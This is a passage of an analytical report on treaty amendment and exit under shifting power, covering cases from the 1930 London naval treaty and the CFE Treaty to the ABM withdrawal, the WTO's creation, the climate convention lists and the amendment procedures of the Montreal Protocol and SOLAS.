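Delegates at a 1927 conference in Geneva failed to agree on limits for cruisers. In London in 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan set limits for the smaller classes of warship. The tonnages below come from NavWeaps' reproduction of the treaty, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

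| Class | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 70% |

Japan's navy had again demanded 70 percent of the American tonnage, and it got 69.75 percent overall. But admirals on both sides of the Pacific cared most about heavy cruisers, where Japan got only 60 percent by tonnage, or two thirds by number of ships (12 against 18). The United States also agreed to finish its last three heavy cruisers late. It planned to have 150,000 tons of them by 1935, so Japan would have about 72 percent of the American tonnage that year and a smaller percentage afterwards. Each government could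 therefore cite a figure that would satisfy its critics at home.

The compromise did not satisfy Japan's naval staff. Prime Minister Hamaguchi needed the Emperor's help to get the treaty approved. Six weeks later, a nationalist shot Hamaguchi, who died of his wounds the following year. According to Dingman, Admiral Kanji Katō, who had led the opposition to the treaty, spent the next few years driving its supporters out of influential positions in the navy.

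Article 21 of the London treaty, known as the escalator clause, allowed any of the three to raise its own limit in a class of ship if it thought an outsider's new ships in that class threatened its security. It had to give notice and reasons, and the other two could then raise their limits in proportion. If Britain had raised its destroyer limit by 10 percent because of French building, Japan could have raised its own by 10 percent, or 10,550 tons. The clause let the limits rise without anyone's consent but kept the ratio between the three, so a party that wanted a larger share had to persuade the others.

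The London treaty also contained a savings clause. The treaty was due to expire at the end of 1936, and the parties were to meet in 1935 to write a replacement. Article 23 provided that nothing in the treaty would "prejudice the attitude" of any party at that meeting. Japan could therefore accept a 60 percent ratio in heavy cruisers without conceding that the ratio was fair.

### Japan's demand for parity

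Japan later rejected the idea of a ratio. It proposed a "common upper limit", a single ceiling that every navy could build up to but not exceed. An American account reproduced by ibiblio described this as changing 5-5-3 to either 3-3-3 or 5-5-5.

The Washington treaty's amendment rule was little help to Japan. Under Article XXI, a state that thought a change of circumstances had affected its naval security could require the others to meet, but they could amend the treaty only "by mutual agreement". Ending the treaty was much easier. Under Article XXIII, it ran until 31 December 1936 and would then continue unless one party had given two years' notice, which would end the treaty for all five.

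On 29 December 1934, Japan gave notice to end the treaty, two days before the deadline for the earliest possible termination. *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935) prints the letter. Japan gave notice less than thirteen years after signing the treaty, although *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) places the notice at the end of a 24-year period. Japan had asked the other powers to join it in giving notice, but none would. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Ambassador Saito explained that his government wanted to end the ratio system and found it "inadmissible" for the treaty to continue.

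The American government replied that each nation was entitled to equal security, but that equal navies would not provide it. Hull (1934) made this argument in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* on the day of the notice. *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State* gives the text of a fuller version from January 1936 by Norman Davis, who led the American delegation at the second London conference. Davis argued that a country's defence also depended on its army, air force, fortifications, coastline and distance from its rivals. Japan was far from the United States and had few distant possessions to guard, so with an equal fleet it would dominate its own region. He offered an equal percentage cut for everyone, which would have kept the ratio.

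Davis was relying on the same fact that Japan's planners had used in 1921 to justify a 70 percent ratio, which is that a fleet is more effective close to home. Both governments accepted this and largely agreed on how many ships each side had, but they disagreed about what the ratio should secure. Japan wanted enough strength to be certain of winning in the western Pacific, and the United States wanted to keep some chance of fighting there. No better measure of tonnage could have reconciled those aims. Dingman adds that by 1936 naval ratios had become measures of national status, which made 60 percent harder for the Japanese government to defend at home.

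Japan left the conference on 15 January 1936, and both treaties' limits on fleet size ended that December. The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty that limited the size and guns of individual ships but not the total size of their fleets.

Britain nearly passes the test for entrenchment. It benefited from an identifiable rule, had become weaker relative to Japan and the United States, and joined in refusing the change that Japan sought. But refusing did not preserve the rule, because the limits lapsed by default after Japan gave notice. Likewise, if Brea could end the cod treaty for everyone on two years' notice, Arden's veto over amendments would protect its 70 percent only until the notice period ended.

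### Whom the ratio held back

The ratio was generous to Japan relative to what each country could have built, although it looks like a rule that the strong imposed. Naval Gazing notes that Japan's economy was 18 percent the size of America's, while its tonnage allowance was 60 percent of America's. The comparison is rough, because a government can spend a larger share of a small economy on its navy, as Japan did. Still, the United States had far more room to expand. In July 1940 Congress authorised about 1.3 million tons of new warships in a single act, more than the whole Japanese navy then in service.

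According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan's chief delegate to the conference, Navy Minister Tomosaburō Katō, saw that limits could favour Japan because they would also shrink the American fleet. Kanji Katō, who was no relation, looked only at the ratio between the fleets and thought Japan had lost.

For most of the 1920s, though, Congress, rather than the treaty, held back American naval building. It authorised eight large cruisers but at first paid for only two, although the treaty allowed more. Japan built up to its limits while the United States stayed below its own, and the Japanese fleet reached about 80 percent of American tonnage. President Roosevelt then began building towards the American limits, and in 1934 he persuaded Congress to approve more than a hundred ships over eight years. The ratio had troubled Japan less while the United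 States stayed below its limits, but in 1936 a Japanese spokesman quoted in Papers Past's *Naval Policy* complained that American building up to those limits was causing uneasiness in Japan.

So the treaty probably limited what America could have built more than what it planned to build. The reverse may be true of Japan in the 1930s, when the limits kept its admirals from using plans and money they already had. Samuel Eliot Morison, the American navy's wartime historian, thought the United States would have been better prepared for war without the treaties, while many Japanese writers concluded after 1945 that their country had prospered and gained relative strength under them.

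The dispute was over whether to measure naval power by the ships a state had or the ships it could build. In 1921 the negotiators counted ships, with some credit for those under construction, and left out industrial capacity. Hector Bywater, a British naval correspondent quoted in Papers Past's *The Withdrawal*, took capacity into account when he predicted in January 1936 that the American programme would produce the world's greatest navy by 1942. When the limits ended, the United States was free to use its advantage in industrial capacity, which the ratio had never measured.

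### Counting soldiers in Vienna

The naval powers could at least see one another's battleships, but when NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact later tried to limit troops in central Europe, they never agreed on how many there were. Their talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions opened in Vienna in October 1973 and covered West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg on one side, and East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia on the other.

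NATO believed that the Warsaw Pact had more soldiers and proposed a common ceiling of 700,000 ground troops for each side. The Pact preferred cuts of roughly equal size, which would have preserved any lead it had. In June 1976 the Pact released its own figure for the first time, about 805,000 ground troops. NATO estimated the same forces at about 960,000.

| Ground troops in the area | Number | Cut needed to reach 700,000 |
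|---|---|---|
| NATO, by its own count | 791,000 | 91,000 |
| Warsaw Pact, by its own count | 805,000 | 105,000 |
| Warsaw Pact, by NATO's estimate | 960,000 | 260,000 |

In 1978 the Warsaw Pact accepted the common ceiling in principle. The troop count then mattered more, because each side's starting figure now determined how many soldiers it had to withdraw. The two armies were already nearly equal by the Pact's figures, so similar cuts would be fair, but by NATO's figures the Pact had to withdraw almost three times as many troops as NATO.

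The two sides had no reliable way to settle the difference. NATO's estimate came from intelligence that it did not want to reveal, and the Pact would not provide enough detail about individual units for NATO to check its figures. Part of the gap may have come from differing definitions, since eastern armies used soldiers for construction and other work that western armies gave to civilians. But if the Pact had accepted the higher figure, it would have admitted to giving a false one and had to cut another 155,000 men. As Fearon's work on private information would suggest, each side had reason to doubt a figure that favored the other.

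The two sides' soldiers were also not equivalent, because Soviet troops who left East Germany could return by rail in days, while American troops would have to come back across the Atlantic. NATO raised this point throughout the talks, much as Davis had raised geography in 1936.

The talks faced other obstacles besides the disputed count. In December 1985 NATO dropped its demand that the sides agree on the figures before making any cuts. It proposed a small initial withdrawal, followed by a freeze verified by up to 30 inspections a year. The Pact objected to the inspections, and the talks made no progress. Several governments had never needed the talks to succeed. NATO had entered them partly to fend off American senators who wanted to bring troops home unilaterally, and negotiating was enough to do that. The talks ended in February 1989 without a treaty.

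Just before the talks ended, both alliances published counts of forces across the whole of Europe, NATO in November 1988 and the Warsaw Pact in January 1989.

| | NATO's publication | Warsaw Pact's publication |
|---|---|---|
| NATO troops | 2.21 million | 3.66 million |
| Warsaw Pact troops | 3.09 million | 3.57 million |
| NATO tanks | 16,424 | 30,690 |
| Warsaw Pact tanks | 51,500 | 59,470 |

NATO counted only land forces and found that the Warsaw Pact had nearly 900,000 more troops. The Pact included air forces and navies and found that NATO had slightly more. Their tank figures also differed, partly because NATO left out its own stored tanks and the Pact included light tanks. But both counts gave the Pact a large lead in tanks, and the Pact reported having even more than NATO had attributed to it.

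### Equal ceilings for two blocs

New talks opened in March 1989 and led to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 states signed in Paris on 19 November 1990. The treaty limited five kinds of heavy equipment between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Each bloc could have 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. No single state could hold more than about a third of the two blocs' combined total.

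The parties destroyed or converted more than 50,000 pieces of equipment by the end of 1995. They succeeded partly because equipment was easier to count than soldiers, and governments exchanged detailed lists that inspectors could check on site. The Soviet Union was also now willing to accept inspections and much larger cuts than NATO's. Its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted to reduce military spending and in December 1988 had announced a unilateral cut of 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks.

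The Soviet Union still found ways to reduce how much of its equipment counted under the treaty. Before signing, it moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and armoured vehicles east of the Urals, outside the treaty area. It also reassigned three army divisions to the navy and claimed that their equipment was exempt. The other parties objected, and in June 1991 Moscow agreed to count the divisions' equipment against its limits.

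The treaty counted tanks without regard to quality, so one from the 1950s used up as much of the allowance as the newest American or German model. NATO members therefore gave newer tanks to allies such as Greece and Turkey, which destroyed their oldest ones. In early 1991, American tanks destroyed large numbers of Iraq's Soviet-designed tanks with very few losses. Training and air power explain much of that result, but it was still some evidence against counting all tanks as equal.

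The balance between the blocs lasted only months. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991 and the Soviet Union in December, before the treaty entered into force. In May 1992 the Soviet successor states with territory in the treaty area divided up the Soviet allowance, and Russia's share was 6,400 tanks. The former Pact members still shared one ceiling under the treaty, although they were no longer allies. In March 1999 Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO with combined allowances for 3,522 tanks. NATO members could then hold about 23,500 tanks in the area, almost four times Russia's limit. They held far fewer than they were allowed, so the change in allowances exaggerates the military threat to Russia. Even so, the bloc ceilings no longer matched any actual balance of forces.

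Russia asked for new terms and at first got some. It was fighting in Chechnya and objected to special limits on its northern and southern flanks, and in 1996 the parties agreed to shrink the area those limits covered. In November 1999, 30 states met in Istanbul and signed an adapted treaty that replaced the bloc ceilings with national ones and limited the total forces, including foreign ones, on each state's territory.

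The adapted treaty needed ratification by all 30 parties. Russia ratified it in 2004, but NATO members refused to until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised in Istanbul. Russia replied that those promises were separate from the treaty. By late 2007 it had left most of its bases in Georgia, but it still had troops in Moldova. Meanwhile Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia had joined NATO. They had no treaty limits, because they were not parties to the 1990 treaty and could join only the adapted one, which had not taken effect.

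This case counts against the idea that a rigid amendment rule helps states in decline. Russia, the weakened party, wanted the change. The stronger side held the veto and benefited from the delay, so the case fails the test's third condition. A veto helps whichever party prefers the default outcome. The United States had lost economic weight by the 1970s but still liked its position at the IMF, whereas Russia had lost the allies that justified the old ceilings.

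NATO members made their consent conditional on Russia removing its troops from Georgia and Moldova, much as Arden could attach a condition to its own consent. They had a respectable reason, since both countries wanted the troops gone and Russia had agreed to remove them. But Russia valued its position in Moldova more than the new ceilings, and it could stop complying without losing much. It had fewer tanks than either treaty allowed, so it did not urgently need higher limits, and by 2007 oil revenue had restored much of its confidence.

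Russia suspended its participation on 12 December 2007, although the treaty had no provision for suspension. It stopped sharing data and accepting inspections. NATO members continued to share data with Russia for nearly four years, hoping it would return, and then stopped. Russia completed its formal withdrawal on 7 November 2023, during its invasion of Ukraine, and NATO's treaty members announced the same day that they intended to suspend their participation. They had kept the 1990 text unamended for 24 years, but for the last 16 it had not constrained Russia, the state it was meant to limit.

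## How have states escaped rules they could not amend?

When Russia stopped observing the conventional forces treaty in 2007, it escaped limits that NATO members would not amend, but it never got the new limits it had asked for. Other dissatisfied states have obtained new terms by breaking a treaty, leaving it, threatening to leave, or signing a different one. How much they lost by doing so varied a great deal.

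### Russia and the Black Sea clauses

Britain, France and their allies defeated Russia in the Crimean War and disarmed it in the Black Sea. Article XI of the *Treaty of Paris of 1856* closed the sea to warships "in perpetuity", and Article XIII forbade Russia and the Ottoman Empire to keep naval arsenals on its coast. A separate convention allowed each a few light vessels, and Article XIV of the treaty barred any change to that convention without the consent of the treaty's signatories. The treaty had no exit clause and no general amendment rule, so Russia needed the consent of the powers that had beaten it to lift the limits.

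The terms looked equal, but the Ottomans could keep a fleet just outside the Black Sea and bring it in if war broke out, while Russia would have to build one from nothing. Bederman (1988), in *The 1871 London Declaration, Rebus Sic Stantibus and A Primitivist View*, cites a historian's judgement that no state had to accept such a flagrant limit on its military freedom again until Germany did in 1919.

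Russia tried for fourteen years to get rid of the clauses. In 1866 its foreign minister, Alexander Gorchakov, suggested renouncing them, but he waited until France was losing a war with Prussia. On 31 October 1870, four days after a French army surrendered at Metz, he sent the other powers a circular. Its main point, according to the Presidential Library's *Russia initiated the repeal of the Black Sea neutralization*, was that the tsar could no longer consider himself bound by obligations that limited his rights in the Black Sea.

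Gorchakov argued that circumstances had changed and that others had already broken the treaty. He called the protection that neutralisation gave Russia "no more than a theory", in the text printed in *The Treaty of 1856*, a press report from that November. He complained that two Ottoman principalities had united to form Romania and that foreign warships had entered the Black Sea. These grounds were thin, because Romania had no navy and, according to Bederman's notes, nine warships entered over the whole period, one of them Russian.

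Gorchakov was more candid with the British ambassador. According to *The End of the Crimean System* (Mosse, 1961), he said that Britain would never have made concessions if Russia had asked, but that it was too prudent to fight over an accomplished fact. A semi-official Austrian newspaper, quoted in another report headed *The Treaty of 1856*, claimed that a request would have succeeded. That may be true of Austria, which had favoured revision in 1867, but Russia also needed Britain's agreement.

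The British foreign secretary, Lord Granville, objected only to Russia's claim that one party could release itself from a treaty. He declined to discuss whether Russia's wish was reasonable, so Russia could give way on the principle and still get what it wanted. Meanwhile, a British envoy let Bismarck, the Prussian leader, believe that Britain might go to war. The prime minister, William Gladstone, complained that this suggestion had no foundation, but Granville thought it explained their success. Bismarck had encouraged Russia, but he did not want a wider war before he had finished his war with France, so he proposed a conference.

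The conference opened in London on 17 January 1871. The powers, including Russia, began by declaring that no state could free itself from a treaty or change its terms without the consent of the other parties. On 13 March they signed a new treaty that abolished the Black Sea clauses. It also allowed the Sultan to admit friendly warships through the Straits in peacetime if he needed them to uphold the rest of the 1856 settlement, as Granville told the House of Lords the same day (Hansard).

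Russia therefore agreed to a statement of principle and made a modest concession to the Ottomans. It had also risked a war, and Mosse records that as some of the tsar's ministers left the decisive meeting, they wondered whether they had decided too lightly. Russia's immediate gain was mostly honour. A Russian official had told the Prussian minister that Russia was unlikely to refortify Sevastopol or keep a strong squadron in the Black Sea, and it still had almost no fleet there when it went to war with the Ottomans in 1877.

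Until 1870, the Black Sea clauses nearly met the test for entrenchment. They lasted while Britain had a strong partner on the continent and failed soon after it lost that partner. *Pride and Perseverance* (Møinichen Leonhardsen 2022) treats the episode as an early strategic use of the plea of changed circumstances, which Article 62 of the Vienna Convention now restricts. But the other powers consented to release Russia because none of them was willing to fight for the clauses, not because the plea persuaded them.

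### Leaving the ABM Treaty

The United States could leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 without repudiating it, because the treaty had an exit clause. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed not to build defences against long-range missiles that covered their whole territory. They reasoned that a state facing such a defence might build more missiles to overwhelm it (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017). From 1974, each could keep one site with up to 100 interceptors. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union defended Moscow, while the United States deactivated its only site in 1976. The treaty did little to constrain the United States for the next two decades.

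An amendment needed the agreement of both sides. Under the text published by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, a joint commission was to consider strategic changes and proposals for amendment, but it could not impose changes. Either side could leave if extraordinary events jeopardised its supreme interests, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative notes, and had to give only six months' notice. That was not unusually short, since about a quarter of the agreements in a sample of 86 that Finke cites had notice periods of four months or less.

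Russia had inherited the Soviet side of the treaty, but by 1999 its output at market exchange rates was about 2 percent of America's. The Clinton administration wanted a limited national missile defence against countries such as North Korea, which had tested a long-range rocket in 1998. In January 2000 it gave Russia a draft amendment that would permit one. The system would have had no more than 100 interceptors, far too few to stop an attack with Russia's several thousand strategic warheads. Russia still refused, partly because it feared that a small system could grow.

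The refusal seemed to work at first. In September 2000 Clinton left the decision on deployment to his successor, citing objections from Russia and American allies as well as doubts about the technology. Two of the three interception tests had failed, so he might have waited even without the objections.

George W. Bush gave the treaty much less weight. Within four months of taking office, Bush had set out a missile defence policy that in all likelihood would mean withdrawal, according to *U.S. Withdrawal from the Antiballistic Missile Treaty* (Rusten, 2010). Talks with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, produced no agreement. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect exactly six months later. Two days later, American officials broke ground for interceptor silos in Alaska.

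Russia responded mildly at first. Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. In May 2002 he and Bush signed a treaty cutting each side's deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. The day after the ABM Treaty ended, however, Russia said it no longer considered itself bound by START II, an earlier agreement that had not entered into force. START II would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads each, which American negotiators had spent years trying to eliminate.

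Specialists still disagree about whether the withdrawal did long-term harm. On the day of the notice, Senator Carl Levin warned of "an action-reaction cycle" in offensive and defensive weapons (PBS, 2001). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the treaty helped make reductions in both arsenals possible. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) counters that American missile defences have not started arms races, and that American restraint under the treaty did not stop the other side from building more missiles.

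The number of Russian warheads continued to fall for years after 2002, which supports the institute's view. The kinds of weapon that Russia developed are evidence against it. In 2018 Putin presented several new ones, including a manoeuvring glider and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as responses to American defences. He had reasons to blame Washington, so his account is weak evidence of why Russia built them, but evading defences is a large part of their purpose.

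The ABM Treaty is the most direct test of whether a weakened party can keep a stronger one bound to a treaty's terms by refusing to amend them. From January 2000 to June 2002, it met all four conditions for entrenchment. Russia benefited from an identifiable rule, had become much weaker and blocked a change that the United States wanted. But its refusal constrained the United States only while the American government thought the treaty worth keeping. Russia also lost the chance to secure a legally binding limit of 100 interceptors. By 2017 the United States had built only 44 in Alaska and California, but it had no obligation to Russia to stop there.

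### A threat to leave the postal union

In 2018 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms on which its 192 members deliver one another's mail. When a Chinese seller posts a small parcel to Ohio, China's postal service collects the postage and pays the US Postal Service a fee, known as terminal dues, to deliver it. The Union set lower fees for countries with less developed postal systems, and China still qualified for a low rate after it became the world's largest exporter of goods. This became a serious complaint as online shopping grew, because an American shop could pay more to send a packet to the next state than a Chinese competitor paid to send one across the Pacific.

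A majority of Universal Postal Union members could change the rates for delivering foreign mail at a congress, which normally met every four years, and no member had a veto. But the United States had one vote, and many members liked the low rates. In October 2018, it gave notice that it would leave the union in a year, but said it would stay if it could set its own rates.

The Union called an extraordinary congress in Geneva in September 2019, only the third in its history. Members first voted 78 to 57 against letting every country set its own rates immediately. The next day they agreed on a compromise by acclamation. Countries that received very large volumes of mail could start setting their own rates for small packets in July 2020, and others could phase them in from 2021. Rates could not exceed 70 percent of the price of comparable domestic post. The United States withdrew its notice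 to leave before it took effect.

Washington's threat to leave was credible, but carrying it out would have been unpleasant. American officials would have had to negotiate separate arrangements with other postal services, and election officials worried about ballots from soldiers and other voters abroad. The other members also had a lot to lose, because a worldwide postal system is worth less without the United States. The United States agreed to contribute 40 million Swiss francs over five years and had to accept that other countries could raise their charges for delivering American packets.

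China was growing richer while it benefited from a category meant for poorer countries, so this was not a declining state holding on to an old privilege. The rates also depended on many other members, some of which were poor and had good reason to resist higher fees. A country with little incoming mail could have made the same complaint, but the other members would have had much less reason to call a special congress to keep it in the Union.

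### From the GATT to the WTO

The United States and the European Community used a more elaborate kind of exit to create the WTO. Under the GATT of 1947, each member had to give every other member its most favourable tariff, which is called most-favoured-nation treatment. Large economies bargained with one another over tariff cuts, and developing countries gained from those cuts without having to offer much in return. Steinberg (2009), in *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations*, says that most developing countries kept their own markets protected.

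In the 1980s American and European companies wanted new rules on services and intellectual property. Most developing countries had refused to sign several earlier agreements that went beyond tariffs, and the GATT's amendment rules let them refuse again. Amending the most-favoured-nation rule required unanimity, and most other amendments bound only the members that accepted them. A new treaty alone would not have ended the holdouts' rights under the old one.

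In 1991, American and European negotiators devised a way around this, which Steinberg says they initially called "the power play". They would sign a new agreement, the GATT 1994, which was identical in substance to the old one but legally separate. They would also withdraw from the GATT of 1947, ending their obligation to give its members their best tariffs. They would then offer those tariffs only to countries that accepted all the main WTO agreements. A country that refused would lose its guaranteed access to the world's two largest markets.

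Neither the United States nor the European Community could have made this threat as effectively alone. Steinberg estimates that the United States produced about 65 percent of the GATT members' combined output in the early years, but less than 40 percent by 1973, when the Community's share was above 20 percent. The American share had fallen further by the time of the threat, but the two economies together were still large enough to set terms for the other members.

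*The Transformation of World Trade* (Pauwelyn 2005) reports that all but two of the more than thirty WTO agreements in the resulting package bound all 148 members at the time. The members formally agreed to this by consensus. But as Steinberg argued in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2003), consensus can conceal unequal power, and a bargain that everyone accepts may leave some members worse off.

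In return, the package phased out rich countries' special quotas on textiles and clothing over ten years and gave developing countries a dispute system in which the losing side could no longer block a ruling. Many developing countries had also begun to open their markets before 1991, and some would probably have joined without the threat. But the threat applied to everyone, so the final membership does not show how many joined because of it.

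Their success made later negotiations harder for the United States and Europe. Once developing countries had to make concessions, they began to demand more in exchange. According to Steinberg, they also learned to negotiate over several subjects at once, which made it harder to win over coalition members one at a time with concessions. In the Doha Round, the trade talks that opened in 2001, developing countries repeatedly blocked American and European proposals.

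Steinberg thinks the United States and the European Community could not repeat their plan, because both have signed many regional trade agreements that separately guarantee access to their markets. By 2009 the Community had such agreements with about 40 countries and the United States with 15, and those partners would keep their access if the WTO disappeared. This probably overstates the obstacle, since by Steinberg's figures the American agreements covered nearly a third of American trade, leaving most of it without such protection. The growth of China and India seems at least as important, because a state that threatens to close its market risks more when the other side can close a large market in reply.

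### The climate convention's lists

The 1992 United Nations climate convention listed its richer members by name. Annex I contained the industrialised countries and the former communist states of Europe, which had to adopt policies to limit their emissions. The wealthy countries on a shorter list, Annex II, also had to help pay for action in poorer ones. Every country outside the lists had much lighter duties, whatever happened to its economy afterwards.

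Many of those countries soon changed considerably. In 1992 China emitted about half as much carbon dioxide from fossil fuels as the United States did, but by 2015 it emitted nearly twice as much. Singapore became richer per person than most of the countries in Annex II. South Korea joined the OECD, the group of mostly rich economies that the drafters had used to compile Annex II, but it stayed off both lists.

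The convention made its lists hard to extend. Article 4 provided for a review by the end of 1998, but any resulting change needed "the approval of the Party concerned", so China could refuse to join either list. Getting off a list was difficult too. Turkey, which the drafters had included because it belonged to the OECD, had to wait until 2001 for the other parties to agree to remove it from Annex II.

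The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 kept the same division, setting binding emission targets only for Annex I countries. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 that July against joining any such agreement unless developing countries also accepted commitments for the same period. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Canada withdrew in 2012 after missing its target. By then the countries with binding targets produced a small and shrinking share of the world's emissions.

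Governments eventually left the lists in the annexes alone and wrote a new treaty, the Paris Agreement of 2015, which does not use them. Every party must submit a national plan for limiting emissions and report on its progress, but it chooses its own target and has no legal duty to meet it. According to Kruck and Zangl, part of the bargain behind this approach was that the United States and the European Union offered more climate finance in exchange for commitments from the emerging powers to reduce carbon emissions.

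The Paris Agreement brought China and India into the same system as the United States, but rich countries had to give up on binding emissions targets for all countries, including China. Responsibility for finance remained divided much as before. The agreement requires "developed" countries to provide money and only encourages others to do so. It defines neither group, and the 1992 lists still influence who belongs in each. When governments set a new goal of $300 billion a year in 2024, they again asked developed countries to take the lead and kept contributions from developing countries voluntary.

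The case fails the test for entrenchment, which requires a loss of power, because China and Singapore became stronger. They still benefited from a fixed list and a right to refuse a change in status, features that might also help a declining state. The drafters chose the listed countries by their position in 1992 and included no formula for adding a country once its income or emissions passed a threshold. The fixed list therefore favoured the countries left off it, several of which were rising.

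The lists have a reasonable defence. When the convention was signed, China and India had contributed far less than the rich countries to the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, and India's emissions per person are still low. If the lists represented responsibility for past emissions, later growth would weaken the case for them more slowly. But that argument is harder to make for Singapore or the Gulf states.

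### Why the price of escape varied

In the cod example, Brea would lose harbours and trade by leaving. The historical cases suggest that it also matters whether a state can regain those benefits another way.

| Party seeking change | Main risk of leaving or breaking the rule | Other benefits at stake | What the new terms cost it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1870 | War with Britain | Recognition of its rights by the other powers | Accepting that changes need consent |
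| United States, 2001 | More or better Russian missiles | Few, since the treaty covered one subject | START II's ban on certain Russian missiles |
| United States, 2018 | Disrupted mail | A single worldwide delivery network | 40 million Swiss francs and higher charges on its own mail |
| United States and European Community, 1991 | Losing guaranteed access to other markets | Low tariffs, which they could offer again | Concessions on textiles and stronger opposition later |
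| Rich countries in climate talks, before 2015 | Weaker cooperation on emissions | Almost universal membership | Binding targets and more finance |

The ABM Treaty had the weakest hold on its members. It dealt only with missile defence, so Russia could not withhold access to harbours or tariff concessions when the United States left. The Universal Postal Union was much more useful to its members, and the United States could not easily have rebuilt the network alone. That gave both sides a reason to settle before the US withdrawal notice expired.

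The GATT was worth far more than either, yet its value did little to protect the developing countries' old terms. Much of that value came from access to the markets of the United States and the European Community, which they could take with them into a new treaty. So adding benefits to a treaty gives a dissatisfied party more to lose by leaving only if the other parties control those benefits. This is a serious weakness for a declining state, because it may have less and less to withhold.

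Leaving an arms treaty also frees the other side. Japan left the naval treaties as lawfully as the United States left the ABM Treaty, but Japan's exit freed a rival that could build far more ships. When the United States left in 2002, Russia could not build a comparable missile defence and already had more than enough warheads to overwhelm the American one. The United States lost less than Japan by leaving because the ABM Treaty had prevented little that Russia could afford to do.

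These cases probably make escape look easier than it is, because each involves a great power or a group of rich countries and each ended with some relief from the old rule. Brazil and India have wanted permanent seats on the Security Council for decades, but leaving the United Nations would not give them seats anywhere else.

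## Which treaty designs let rules change without every party's consent?

Leaving a treaty, or threatening to leave, is a drastic way to change one rule. The cod treaty's negotiators could have avoided the need for this by, for example, tying the quotas to the size of each fleet or giving the quotas an end date. Governments have tried both designs, and others that rely on majority votes or treat silence as consent.

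### Adjustment by majority

The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* limits chemicals such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its drafters expected the science to change, so they made the numbers easier to alter than the rest of the text. Article 2(9) lets the parties adjust how much of a listed chemical each may produce or consume, and by when. They can also revise the figures for how strongly each chemical depletes ozone or warms the climate.

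A proposal must reach all the parties at least six months before they meet. They first try to reach consensus. If that fails, two thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, provided they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed countries voting. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after official notice.

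Under the original rule, the two-thirds majority needed for an adjustment had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the listed chemicals. UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* replaced that condition with separate majorities. Weighting by consumption favoured the industrialised countries, which used most of the CFCs in 1987, but their advantage would not have lasted. They stopped using CFCs almost entirely by 1996, while developing countries had about another decade to do so. By the late 1990s, developing countries would have accounted for most of the consumption that counted and could have blocked any adjustment.

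The separate majorities now protect developed countries more than developing ones. Suppose that 150 developing and 50 developed countries vote, which is close to the present membership. Any 67 opponents can defeat a proposal by denying it a two-thirds majority. Developed countries can also block it through their separate majority with only 25 opponents. Developing countries would need 75 to do the same, more than the 67 that are already enough, so their separate majority gives them no extra power.

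The parties have not yet had to count votes in this way. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings between 1990 and 2018, and the parties adopted all of them by consensus. The 1987 text would have halved developed countries' CFC use by the end of the century. Two rounds of adjustment turned that into a complete phase-out by 1996, apart from a few essential uses. By cutting every country's limit to zero, they also removed an old advantage of the heaviest users, who had the largest allowances when limits were set as a percentage of 1986 consumption.

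Circumstances probably explain this record as much as the voting rule does. Chemical companies had found substitutes for many uses, and a fund paid developing countries' extra costs. The possibility of a vote may have discouraged holdouts, but there is no way to tell how often.

The main weakness of Article 2(9) is that it covers only chemicals already on the list. Adding one takes an ordinary amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it. In June 1990 the parties used both procedures at the same meeting. Their adjustments took effect for everyone in March 1991. The amendment, which added methyl chloroform and other chemicals, took effect in August 1992, and only for the states that had ratified it. The parties used the slower amendment procedure again in 2016 to add hydrofluorocarbons, greenhouse gases that had replaced many of the older chemicals.

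The London Amendment gave holdouts a reason to ratify. A state that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for trade in that chemical, and the parties must restrict that trade.

### Acceptance by silence

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) sets standards for ships' construction, lifeboats, radios and fire protection. Under its 1960 version, an amendment took effect only after two thirds of the parties had formally accepted it. The parties adopted several sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none took effect because too few governments formally accepted them.

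The 1974 version began treating a government's silence as consent to technical amendments, a procedure called tacit acceptance. A committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) can adopt a technical amendment with the votes of two thirds of the parties present and voting. The amendment then counts as accepted after two years, or after a shorter period of at least one year set by the committee, unless enough parties object within that time. Blocking it requires objections from more than a third of the parties (57 of 168), or from any group of parties whose merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's gross tonnage, a measure of ships' volume.

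The UK Government's *TS 7.2020 Amendments Int Conv SOLAS 1974* (2020) contains a typical resolution, which changed the code on life-saving equipment. The committee adopted it in May 2014 and gave governments until 1 July 2015 to object. Too few objected to block the change, so it took effect six months after that deadline.

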